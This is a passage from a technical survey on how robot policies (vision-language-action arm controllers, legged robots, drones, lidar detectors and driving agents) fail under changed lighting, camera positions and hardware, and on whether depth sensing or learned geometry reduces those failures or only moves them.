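| Instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 67.5% |

Changing the scene camera or the arm's starting pose lowered scores by about 60 points on average, twice as much as changing the lighting. The effect varied widely between models, though. OpenVLA almost always failed in new lighting, while OpenVLA-OFT lost only 11 points.

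A wrist camera accounts for some of this difference. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of trials with a wrist camera after the scene camera changed, and in 17% without one. The wrist camera also helped in new lighting (86% against 68%). This agrees with the earlier results for hand cameras. However, the version without a wrist camera did slightly better with a new starting pose, perhaps because moving the arm also moves the wrist camera.

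When Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. With both images black, the success rate fell almost to zero. They conclude that the wrist view supplies close-range geometry that lighting barely affects. The wrist view was often enough to complete a task, but the test didn't measure how much the lighting changed that view.

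A model can also score well by ignoring an input. Rewriting the instructions hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but on one set of tasks the model did about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero. Several models ignored extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised its position (a form of shortcut learning).

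### Changes to the robot's setup

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. It varied 11 properties at five levels of severity, including the positions of both cameras and the robot's base, the table height and the strength of the motor commands. Of the nine VLAs tested, six succeeded in 95% to 98% of standard trials, and the other three in 84% to 92%.

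Pooled over the eight models that ran every set of tasks, success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the scene camera lowered success the most, cutting it to 44.8% at the middle level. Turning the camera in place and moving the robot's base had the next largest effects.

Some of these faults would affect a robot with a depth sensor just as much. If the motors carry out every command 20% too strongly, for example, neither a colour image nor a depth map shows anything unusual until the arm has moved. Cui and colleagues also rotated the direction of the arm's movements, as a calibration error would, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 67% of those trials, averaged over the five levels.

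### Faults in the colour image

*LIBERO-Plus* groups together several image faults that do very different amounts of harm. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 faults and calculated how much of its normal success each model kept. π0.5 kept 77% under changed brightness or added shadows, but only 34% under motion blur or poor focus. It kept 67% under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. Blocking part of the view did the most damage on average, leaving 33% of normal success.

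Some difference between the normal and altered trials other than the faults may have caused part of these losses. TBD-VLA, another of the seven models, kept about 68% of its success at all three strengths of motion blur. If blur caused the whole loss, we would expect the loss to grow as the blur got stronger. Comparisons between faults are therefore more reliable than the absolute losses.

The two benchmarks also gave conflicting results on proprioception. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the gripper's reported position cut every model's success to at most 51% of normal. Cui and colleagues added noise to the same reading and saw no drop, even though both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. In a further test, OpenVLA-OFT did as well as usual on one set of tasks even when the reported position was fully corrupted. The studies used different software and noise settings, but neither explains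 such a large difference.

Some failures in bad light start before the image reaches the policy. A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor measurements into a colour image by adjusting properties such as exposure and colour balance. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied these adjustments separately and found that exposure mattered most. Storing colours less precisely had little effect on VLAs, even with only three bits (eight levels) per colour value.

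They then replaced the fixed processor with a small network. It combines six recent raw frames to reduce noise, then chooses an exposure, a colour balance, a colour correction and a contrast curve. If it chooses an exposure of e, it multiplies the brightness by 2ᵉ, so e = 2 makes the image four times as bright. The network learned mainly from the VLA's errors in predicting actions, while the VLA itself stayed unchanged. These are π0.5's success rates on LIBERO:

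| Simulated light | Standard processing | RawVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark | 4% | 39% |
| Dark | 60% | 89% |
| Normal | 97% | 96% |
| Too bright | 76% | 82% |
| Extremely bright | 22% | 67% |

A colour-only VLA can therefore recover much of its lost success without retraining or depth information. But the image processor had been trained on demonstrations replayed under changed lighting, so this didn't test lighting that was new to every part of the system. The raw measurements in LIBERO were also approximated from ordinary simulated images.

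### Which shifts do more harm?

In *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-RIG*, geometric shifts, especially moved cameras, do the most harm. This ranking depends on how large each change is, and no common scale exists for comparing 20° of camera movement with a dimmer lamp. Lighting looks like a minor problem only when the changes are moderate. π0 succeeded in 80% of trials under the lighting changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, but in only 7% in the extreme darkness that Liu and colleagues simulated.

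A depth sensor therefore adds less in moderate light, where VLAs with wrist cameras already tolerate many of the changes in appearance that a depth map would hide. It could help much more in near darkness, because many depth cameras project their own infrared light.

In the earlier experiments, point clouds and VGP handled moved cameras by combining depth with the camera's known position. *LIBERO-RIG* gave its policies no such information, so its results aren't directly comparable. None of these benchmarks compared the same VLA with and without a depth sensor, so they show where geometry might help but not how much a sensor would add.

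### Geometry from colour images

There are three main ways to give a VLA information about geometry without a depth sensor. The first is to have a network estimate depth or 3D features while the robot runs and pass them to the policy. The other two use geometry only during training, so the robot's inputs stay the same. One trains the VLA to predict depth as a side task, and the other trains it to make its internal features resemble those of a 3D vision model.

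*QDepth-VLA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the side-task approach. An existing network estimated depth maps for the training videos. A second network compressed each map into a 16 × 16 grid of codes, each from a set of 256, and the VLA learned to predict both these codes and the robot's actions. Because the VLA predicts codes instead of exact distances, it doesn't have to reproduce every pixel.

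Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 60.0% to 68.5%, but most of that gain may not have come from learning about depth. The VLA reached 65.6% with the extra module but no training to predict depth. Adding that training contributed the other 2.9 points, though it lowered success at stacking blocks from 42.9% to 39.6%. On a real robot, the full system succeeded in 17 of 40 trials and the ordinary VLA in 13.

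#### Aligning features step by step

In *Spatial Forcing*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) first froze a VLA trained on colour images and trained a small network to read depth from its internal features, but the resulting depth maps had no meaningful structure. To add geometric information to those features, they used VGGT, a network pretrained to estimate depth maps, camera positions and point clouds from ordinary images.

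During training, VGGT and the VLA process the same camera images. For each image location i, VGGT produces a list of numbers, fᵢ, from which its later layers could compute depth. The VLA produces its own list for that location, and a small network converts it to the same length, giving gᵢ. Li and colleagues also add a code for the location to fᵢ, so that the target keeps the order of the image patches. The alignment loss is then:

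L_align = −(1/N) × Σ cos(gᵢ, fᵢ)

Here N is the number of locations, and cos(g, f) = g · f / (|g| |f|) measures whether two lists point in the same direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Training minimises the total loss:

L = L_action + α × L_align

The weight α sets how much alignment matters compared with predicting the right action. The VLA must therefore learn features that both support its actions and resemble those of a network that encodes 3D structure. After training, the robot no longer needs VGGT or the small conversion network, so the VLA runs at its usual speed.

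On the standard LIBERO tasks, aligning the VLA with VGGT raised average success from 92.7% to 96.9%. Aligning it with two image models that had no 3D training gave 94.0% and 94.1%. So about a third of the gain came with any good visual features, while the rest seems to depend on VGGT.

The size of that second part is uncertain because results varied with the layer that Li and colleagues aligned. Success on the long tasks was 94% with layer 24 of 32 and 92% with layer 8, but only 83% to 85% with layers 1, 16 and 32, below the 86% achieved without alignment. They argue that fairly deep layers work best, but the irregular pattern suggests that chance differences in training may also have affected the results.

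### FALCON with and without depth

The comparisons above show that geometric training helps on familiar tasks, but not whether it can replace a sensor when conditions change. *From Spatial to Actions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with FALCON, a VLA with an additional network, built on VGGT's design, that extracts 3D features from the scene camera's image. FALCON adds these features just before it chooses an action, so they don't interfere with the part of the model that interprets images and language.

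The additional network can also accept a depth map and the camera's position. During training, Zhang and colleagues included each at random, much as in modality dropout, so that the network could work with or without them.

The experiments used CALVIN, a benchmark with four simulated environments (A, B, C and D) that differ in their textures and in the positions of fixed parts such as drawers and switches. A robot arm attempts up to five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before its first failure. Every test takes place in environment D.

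| Model | Input during the test | Trained in A, B, C and D | Trained in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline VLA | RGB | 4.01 | 3.48 |
| Baseline VLA with a point-cloud encoder | RGB-D | 4.05 | 3.98 |
| FALCON | RGB | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| FALCON, trained and tested with depth | RGB-D | 4.09 | 3.97 |
| FALCON, trained with depth but tested without | RGB | 4.07 | 3.95 |

When the training included environment D, all the scores were close. When D was unfamiliar, true depth raised the baseline's score by 0.50 tasks, and FALCON's colour-based features raised it by 0.43. Adding depth to FALCON brought only another 0.06. Most of the benefit of the sensor was therefore available from colour images, at least in this simulator. (FALCON's headline score in the same setting is 4.40, so the scores in the table are best compared only with one another.)

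The baseline with a small point-cloud encoder scored 3.98, level with FALCON on the same inputs, although FALCON's additional network has about a billion parameters and extensive pretraining. The result therefore doesn't show that FALCON uses depth better than simpler designs. Appearance and geometry both change in environment D, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The simulated sensor also had none of the holes that removed most of depth's benefit in the study by Rasool and colleagues, so a real sensor might have added less.

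The version of FALCON trained with depth completed only 0.02 fewer tasks when depth was missing, unlike the policies in earlier sections that failed when a sensor dropped out. A designer could therefore add a depth camera where practical and use the same model without one elsewhere.

The sensor mattered more in a test on a real robot. When Zhang and colleagues changed the height of a cup that the robot had to place on a cloth, adding depth and the camera's position raised success from 60% to 80%. Depth may have helped by making distance estimates more precise. In CALVIN, the estimates from FALCON's additional network were off by an average of 8.6% with colour alone, compared with 0.9% when it also received depth. At the mug's distance of 0.80 m, an 8.6% error is about 7 cm. FALCON's policy uses the network's features rather than its distance estimates, so it may often work despite such errors,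 but placing a cup at a new height probably requires a better estimate.

### ARGUS under moved cameras

*ARGUS* (Sathua, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) handles changes in camera viewpoint by redrawing the scene from a fixed virtual viewpoint. Two colour cameras film the workspace, and VGGT turns their images into a point cloud. The system converts the cloud to metres, moves it into the robot's coordinates and draws it from the virtual viewpoint. An ordinary Diffusion Policy then uses the resulting image to control the robot.

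The conversion to metres is necessary because VGGT recovers the shape of a scene but not its size. ARGUS compares the known distance between the two cameras with VGGT's estimate:

scale = real distance between cameras / estimated distance between cameras

If the cameras are 0.60 m apart and VGGT places them 0.20 units apart, multiplying every coordinate by 3 converts it to metres. If VGGT places them 0.19 units apart, the factor becomes 3.16, and a point that should be 1.00 m away ends up at 1.05 m. A small error in one estimated distance can therefore shift the estimated position of everything the robot has to grasp.

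Sathua and colleagues trained policies on four real-world tasks with the cameras fixed at one end of a table, then tested them with cameras in five areas around it. VISTA, one of the alternatives, uses an image-generating model to create training views of the same demonstrations from other angles. The table gives successes out of 40 trials per area, totalled over the four tasks.

| Policy | Training area | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Area 5 |
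|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VISTA | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| ARGUS | 35 | 33 | 25 | 27 | 24 |

The ordinary policy failed in every trial in the three areas farthest along the table, while ARGUS succeeded in at least 60%. ARGUS also did better in the training area, so not all of its advantage came from handling new viewpoints. In a separate experiment, Sathua and colleagues replaced the depth sensor of 3D Diffuser Actor, a point-cloud policy, with VGGT's estimates. The two versions performed about equally well across the five areas, which is direct evidence that colour cameras can match a depth sensor when the viewpoint changes.

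The redrawn images were less reliable for precise work. They shifted slightly from one moment to the next, and gaps in the point cloud sometimes hid small objects, so the robot had trouble grasping things like a button. Each prediction also took about half a second, too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. ARGUS also needs at least two cameras in known positions, which Sathua and colleagues measured using printed markers at the start of each demonstration.

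### When the image misleads the estimator

Like a depth-completion network, an estimator depends on the colour image. If c is the colour image and g the estimator, the policy's action is:

a = π(c, g(c))

New lighting changes c, so it can change the estimate g(c) as well. How much it does so depends on the estimator's training.

Suppose a shadow makes the estimator place the rim of the mug at 0.84 m instead of 0.80 m. The formulas from the first section then put the rim 4 cm too far away and almost 1 cm too far to the side. The policy receives a complete, plausible set of coordinates with no sign that anything is wrong.

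Depth estimated from a colour image is also a poor backup when that image is damaged. In *RobustNav*, clean depth readings protected point-goal agents from dirt on the colour camera's lens. If those agents had estimated depth from the dirty image, the same dirt could have spoiled both inputs.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. FALCON did well in CALVIN's unfamiliar environment, so its 3D features must have tolerated some change in texture. But Sathua and colleagues deliberately kept the scene the same between training and testing, so we can't draw conclusions about changes in appearance from their results. The main experiments with FALCON and ARGUS don't measure how an estimator's errors grow in dim light or under blur, or how many of the robot's failures those errors cause.

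*Spatial Forcing* provides the closest test of lighting. A real robot stacked glass cups under varying light, and the aligned VLA's success rate was 47.5 points higher than the ordinary VLA's over 40 trials. Li and colleagues suggest that alignment kept the VLA from relying on misleading reflections. However, they trained one model to handle all the task's variations, so the lighting may not have been new to it. The aligned VLA also used no estimator when it ran, so the result doesn't show how reliable estimated depth is in such light.

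An estimator may still do better than a depth sensor with objects like these cups, because glass often leaves holes in a sensor's depth map. Replacing the sensor with an estimator may reduce failures caused by glass and strong sunlight but add failures caused by darkness and blur.

### More varied data or explicit geometry?

Developers can also try to make a colour-only VLA robust by training it on more varied images. *LIBERO-RIG* includes a comparison of OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, which has the same design but was trained further on the changes used in *LIBERO-Plus*. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA-OFT, OFT-Plus, π0 and π0.5, averaged over the five levels of severity.

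| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% | 57.5% | 74.2% |
| Scene camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrist camera moved | 73.0% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| Robot's base moved | 58.9% | 60.8% | 61.6% | 78.3% |
| Table height | 80.3% | 78.5% | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| Commands rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 75.1% |

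The additional training raised success by 20 points when the scene camera moved and by 17 when it turned. It made almost no difference when the wrist camera moved, although that also changes the viewpoint. The VLA seems to have learned to handle the changes included in the varied data without gaining a more general understanding of geometry.

Pretraining may also help with changes that varied camera views would not cover, since π0.5 did better than π0 in every row except the one for the wrist camera. But the two models differ in more than their pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Fei and colleagues credit varied training for the robustness of π0 and π0-fast, yet π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% when they changed the scene camera.

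Liu and colleagues found that training with random lighting, textures and clutter made policies moderately more robust to image processing, but very dark or very bright exposures still caused many failures.

Explicit geometry helps most clearly when demonstrations are scarce. Sathua and colleagues also trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, with the cameras in new positions each time. Across the five test areas, ARGUS succeeded in 133 of 200 trials and ordinary Diffusion Policy in 41. KYC, which gives the policy each camera's position but no estimate of depth, succeeded in 30. A hundred demonstrations from varied viewpoints were not enough for the ordinary policy to learn what ARGUS computes from the cameras' positions.

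A large VLA has far more data to learn from, and it may not need to know where the camera is. The VLAs in *LIBERO-RIG* received no information about camera movements, yet π0.5 succeeded in 74% of the trials where a camera had moved. ARGUS handled larger changes of viewpoint with much less training, but only with accurate camera positions. If someone knocks a camera without noticing, ARGUS will draw the scene in the wrong place until someone measures the camera's position again.

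## Do legged, flying and driving robots show the same pattern?

Sensors that measure shape also help walking, flying and driving robots cope with places that look unfamiliar, but even accurate readings can mislead. A walking robot may step onto deep snow that its height map shows as solid ground. A lidar system trained in Germany draws boxes that are too small around American cars. Drones trained on simulated depth have flown through real forests, but some crashed because an obstacle came into view too late.

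### Ground that gives way

Miki, Lee and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot (*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, 2022). Stereo cameras or lidar supply points for a height map, which is a grid of ground heights. The controller receives proprioception and heights sampled around each foot.

Some errors in the map come from the sensor. For example, a reflective metal floor appeared as a trench, and snow gave the stereo cameras so little texture that the map stayed empty. Other errors would remain even with a perfect sensor. The sensor correctly measures the top of deep snow or soft grass, but the robot's foot sinks through it. A grid with one height per cell also can't show the space under a branch, so the branch looks like a tall obstacle. In the notation used earlier, the height at which the ground bears weight belongs to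 u, and the sensor doesn't record it.

The robot's feet can supply this information, but only after contact. Miki and colleagues taught the controller to use it in two stages. They first trained a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions and reconstruct the true terrain from unreliable height samples. In 60% of training episodes, the samples had ordinary noise. In 30%, they had large offsets, as in deep snow or after an error in the robot's estimated position. In the other 10%, they were so noisy that they were useless. Some offsets also changed from one patch of ground to the next. Like modality dropout, this training forced the student to learn to walk even when one input was useless.

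The student combines its inputs with a gate:

b′ = RNN(p, e, m)

α = σ(g(b′))

b = k(b′) + α × e

Here p stands for proprioception, e for the features from the height samples and m for the network's memory of earlier steps. The recurrent network (RNN) combines them into a first estimate, b′. From this estimate, the small network g and the function σ compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each height feature. If a feature has the value 0.8, a weight of 0.9 passes on 0.72 and a weight of 0.05 passes on 0.04. Another small network, k, processes b′. The sum of its output and the weighted height features, b, goes to the part of the policy that chooses the action. The height features also enter b′ directly, so low weights reduce their influence but don't remove it.

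Miki and colleagues tested the controller with a misleading height map by putting a foam block in the robot's path. The robot prepared to step on the block as if it were solid, but once its foot sank in, the controller lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the new estimate after the foot lifted. The sensors mostly missed a transparent block, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until it touched the block, and the controller then raised its estimate. The robot also climbed two stairs with its sensors covered, although it hit the first stair and landed hard on the way down.

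In field tests on snow, in forests and underground, the robot never fell. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than the time a hiking planner gives for people, and stopped only for a detached shoe and new batteries. An earlier controller that used only proprioception began to fail at steps of 20 cm, while the new controller reliably climbed steps of 30.5 cm. The new controller also walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier one. The two controllers differed in their training as well as their sensors, so the height map may not explain all of the improvement.

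*LoComposition* (2026) gives a closer comparison because it removes the height map from one training method. Without the map, the robot could cross only much easier terrain, and it held one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles.

Contact can also come too late to help. Miki and colleagues note that the map has no readings for ground hidden behind an edge. The controller treats that ground as a continuation of the surface, so the robot might step off a narrow cliff.

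### Snow, grass and damaged depth images

Without information about softness, a robot can also avoid ground it could cross. *Omni-Perception* (2025) describes a legged robot that treated dense grass beside a narrow path as an obstacle. It moved away into the grass on the other side, where it registered danger all around it and failed its mission. The opposite error, entering ground too soft to cross, can be just as serious. In a forest survey described in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), a robot sank up to its body in a bog and could not continue.

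Colour might help, since snow and moss look different from rock. *SABER* (2026) argues that a policy able to recognise such materials could avoid a bad step, whereas Miki's controller corrects its estimate only after taking one. But colour can also mislead. *CART* (2026) gives the example of snow over grass, where the surface's appearance doesn't show how it will behave underfoot. Its method compares the robot's view of the terrain with feedback from its steps.

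Other recent systems concentrate on damaged depth images. *PROOF* (2026) switches to proprioception when the depth input looks unlike the training data. RENet, as *REDACT* (2026) describes it, makes the same switch when a network trained on normal depth images can't reconstruct the current one. *CAP* (2026) instead blends both inputs continuously. These methods suit a dirty or blinded camera, but they may not help with snow, because a smooth layer of snow can produce an ordinary depth image.

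### Simulated stereo errors for a real drone

A drone can't rely on touch to get past an obstacle, since the first contact may end the flight. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained a drone policy that received a depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the desired direction of flight. The policy proposed three short paths and estimated the collision risk of each. It learned entirely in simulation by imitating a planner that had a complete 3D map. The training courses contained only simple objects, such as schematic trees, cylinders and cubes.

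Depth images removed most of the visual difference between these courses and a real forest. But real stereo cameras make errors that perfect simulated depth would lack, so Loquercio and colleagues rendered each simulated scene from two viewpoints and computed depth with a stereo-matching algorithm. The RealSense camera on the real drone uses similar principles, so the simulated and real depth images had similar holes and wrong distances. This similarity may explain why the approach worked, while general-purpose depth noise made Gervet and colleagues' navigation policy worse in real homes.

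To test how much the remaining errors mattered, a simulated drone had to avoid a pole 6 m ahead, with ten flights at each speed. With stereo depth instead of perfect depth, the policy succeeded on one fewer of the ten flights at 10 m/s and equally often at lower speeds. It could not have learned to ignore depth, as the robot-arm policies trained with holes mostly did, because it had no other view of the obstacles. With stereo depth, a conventional planner that built a map failed every flight at 5 m/s and above because it needed two or three observations to confirm an obstacle.

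Loquercio and colleagues then made 56 real flights without retraining the policy. In forests and snowy mountains, the drone never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. It completed eight of ten flights at 7 m/s and 60% at 10 m/s. In human-made surroundings, including ruins and a hangar with an exit only 0.8 m wide, it made 25 flights at up to 7 m/s without a crash.

Unfamiliar textures aren't among the reported causes of failure. Both crashes at 7 m/s happened because the drone turned so fast that obstacles entered its view late. At 10 m/s, most crashes occurred near openings less than a metre wide. Motion blur and differences between the simulated and real drone also mattered more at that speed, and even the planner used to train the policy often failed to find a safe path.

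### Colour against depth in flight

Loquercio and colleagues didn't train a colour policy, so their flights can't show how much depth helped. *Stereo-Planner* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison in simulation. The team trained planners among plain obstacles with little texture, then tested them in a forest and an industrial site with very different textures and lighting. The table shows success rates at 8 m/s on 100 routes in each place.

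| Planner | Input | Forest | Industrial site |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOPO V2 | Perfect depth | 97% | 93% |
| Stereo-Planner, no pretraining | Two colour images | 2% | 27% |
| Stereo-Planner, pretrained on images (DINOv2) | Two colour images | 5% | 62% |
| Stereo-Planner, pretrained on geometry (Depth Anything 3) | Two colour images | 95% | 95% |

Without pretraining, the colour planner almost always failed in the forest, while the depth planner had little trouble. But with an encoder pretrained to recover geometry, colour worked about as well as perfect depth. This agrees with the results for FALCON and ARGUS on robot arms. YOPO V2 has a different design from Stereo-Planner, so the small differences between the top and bottom rows are little evidence about the sensors. The test also gave YOPO V2 better depth than a real camera would.

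Stereo-Planner saves time by using the encoder's geometric features without producing a depth map. Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 76 for YOPO V2 when it used depth maps estimated by a large version of Depth Anything 3. At 8 m/s, the drone travels about 16 cm in 20 milliseconds and 61 cm in 76. YOPO V2's success rate with these estimated maps fell markedly as speed increased.

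Changing the lens spacing caused another problem. The stereo formula given earlier shows that halving the spacing halves the distance that a given disparity represents. Shen and colleagues took a version trained only with lenses 20 cm apart and gave it the same images with a supplied spacing of 10 cm. It planned nearly the same path and hit obstacles that were closer than the path allowed for. Training with many simulated spacings largely solved this.

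Better training can't recover an obstacle that the camera doesn't resolve. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) found that filling gaps in depth images made nearby branches easier to detect but could not restore branches thinner than a pixel. To a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a 5 mm twig 4 m away is three quarters of a pixel wide. A drone flying at 7 m/s would reach it in less than 0.6 seconds.

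A limited field of view also remains a problem. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that averaged 7 m/s through a forest. In simulation with many moving obstacles, it succeeded in 64% of trials, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from the sensor's blind spots.

### German boxes on American cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested software that finds cars in lidar point clouds and draws a 3D box around each. The detectors received no camera images, so colour changes could not explain their failures. The data came from KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and four datasets recorded mainly in American cities.

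The main score is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if the volume it shares with the true box is more than 70% of the total volume the two boxes cover. The table gives scores for unobstructed cars within 30 m in KITTI and Waymo, one of the American datasets.

| Detector | Tested on Waymo (US) | Tested on KITTI (Germany) |
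|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| Trained on the other dataset | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Same, with average size difference added to each box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Same, after further training on resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Same, after further training on ten local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Same, with each detected car's true size | 77.1 | 78.2 |

The detectors trained elsewhere found most of the cars but drew inaccurate boxes around them. When Wang and colleagues set the required overlap between predicted and true boxes below 0.4 on KITTI, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as those trained on KITTI. Lidar captures a car from only one side, so the network estimates the car's full size partly from the cars in its training data. American cars are larger on average, and a detector trained in one country kept predicting the sizes common there.

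Small errors in each dimension add up. Suppose a truck is 5.0 m long, 2.0 m wide and 1.9 m high, and the detector places a box of 4.0 × 1.8 × 1.5 m entirely inside it. From above, the boxes overlap by 7.2 / 10 = 0.72, which is just enough to count as a detection. In 3D, they overlap by 10.8 / 19 = 0.57, which counts as a failure. In the real results, the KITTI detector likewise scored much higher on Waymo when boxes were compared from above (45.2) than in 3D (11.9).

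Adding the average size difference to each predicted box helped little or made things worse. The detectors had already partly adjusted their boxes to the new cars, so the full correction could overshoot. Resizing the cars in the original training data, including their lidar points, and training the detector further worked better. This required only the average car size in the new place, which Wang and colleagues suggest getting from vehicle offices or sales data.

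The last row of the table probably overstates how much of the loss came from car size, because true sizes could also improve a detector trained locally. On Argoverse, another American dataset, the KITTI detector scored 65.7 with true sizes, while a detector trained on Argoverse scored 57.8 without them. Some losses between datasets may also come from the change of lidar, since Waymo has about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore.

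### Driving with cameras, lidar or perfect positions

A box that is too short doesn't necessarily cause a crash, so it is also useful to test complete driving agents. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, did this in the CARLA driving simulator. They paired familiar routes with altered versions in the same place and traffic, replacing pedestrians with animals, for example, or blocking the road with unfamiliar objects. These are the success rates for the four strongest learned agents:

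| Agent | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |

TransFuser++ did best on the altered routes, but HiP-AD, which had no lidar, lost fewer points. The agents also differ in design and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of lidar. PlanT 2.0 lost 27 points, the most of the four, even though it had no sensor errors or unfamiliar textures to deal with. It had accurate positions but still hadn't learned to avoid whatever blocks the road.

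Several failures came from shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 had learned to go around construction sites marked by traffic cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0's combined score for success and driving quality fell from 100 to 0. Removing the sign instead lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0, but SimLingo's only from 76 to 56. The researchers take this as evidence that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the lidar pattern of a standard construction site. If so, shape had become a spurious cue, as table height could in the earlier example of two laboratories.

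Another test put a large wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. The photograph could fool a camera but not a lidar, yet all four agents scored zero, including TransFuser++. A score of zero means they also failed when the wall had no road printed on it, so the photograph can't be the only cause. TransFuser++ had the necessary distance readings but had not learned to stop for an unfamiliar obstacle.

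*Fail2Drive* doesn't test new cities, weather or sensor layouts. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests SparseDrive, a driving model trained only in Boston, on recordings from three districts of Singapore. The average distance between the model's planned path and the recorded one rose from 0.61 m in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 m in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Traffic keeps to the left in Singapore and to the right in Boston, so the right action changed along with the scenery. The model never controlled the car. The test also didn't compare sensors, so it can't show whether lidar would have reduced the drop in performance.

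### Failures left and failures created

Measuring shape kept colour changes from disturbing the lidar detectors and helped the drone fly in places that looked nothing like its training courses. It did not prevent other failures. The drone still detected obstacles late, as it would have with a colour camera, and Wang and colleagues point out that lidar and stereo cameras both capture only one side of a car.

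The height map let ANYmal climb steps that the earlier robot, which had no map, could not, but it also led ANYmal to step onto foam as if it were solid. More precise distance readings would not have prevented this, because the map already showed the top of the foam in the right place. ANYmal could detect only through its feet whether the foam would hold its weight.

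## How can one tell whether a sensor change reduced failures or only moved them?

To tell whether a sensor change reduced failures overall, a developer needs to know how often the robot will meet each condition and how often the agent fails there with and without the change. A lower failure rate in one test is not enough, because the new sensor may fail in conditions the test left out. Several kinds of test help measure these failure rates, but many published comparisons have faults that favour one sensor.

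### Adding up failures by condition

An agent's overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

F = Σ p(c) × f(c)

Here p(c) is the share of attempts made in condition c, and f(c) is the share of those attempts that fail. The table shows an invented example with two versions of a robot, one using RGB and one using depth.

| Condition | How common | RGB fails | Depth fails | RGB's contribution to F | Depth's contribution to F |
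|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 70% | 10% | 8% | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Changed lighting | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Reflective surfaces | 10% | 15% | 70% | 1.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | | 18.5% | 14.6% |

Switching to depth reduces failures by 9.4 points in the first two conditions but adds 5.5 points on reflective surfaces. The robot fails less often overall, but a new kind of failure offsets more than half of the improvement in the first two conditions.

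Now suppose the robot moves to a building with steadier lighting and more glass and metal, where the three conditions make up 60%, 10% and 30% of attempts. RGB then fails in 15.5% of attempts and depth in 26.8%. Neither agent has changed, but RGB is now the much better choice. If lighting changes still affected 20% of attempts, depth would be better only if reflective surfaces affected less than about 17%. The better choice depends on the mix of conditions unless one sensor does at least as well as the other in every condition.

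A benchmark's average score also depends on how much weight each condition gets, and those weights rarely match a real workplace. In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues weight their 11 hardware changes equally, and they don't claim that even the mildest levels represent the drift of real robots. But they publish the success rate for each change at each severity, so developers can apply their own weights.

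### Running the same episodes with both agents

Failure rates for whole conditions can still hide relocated failures. Suppose the RGB agent fails in 20 of 100 episodes and the depth agent in 15. Depth may have fixed five episodes and broken none, or fixed 15 and broken ten. To find out, a developer can run both agents from the same starting scenes and count the episodes whose outcome changes. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) gives the formula for the net change in success:

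Δ = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / N

In this formula, n₀₁ is the number of episodes that only the new agent completes, n₁₀ is the number that only the old agent completes, and N is the total. The net change is five points in both cases above, but the new sensor caused failures only in the second. The developer can look for something that those ten failures share, such as a metal tray.

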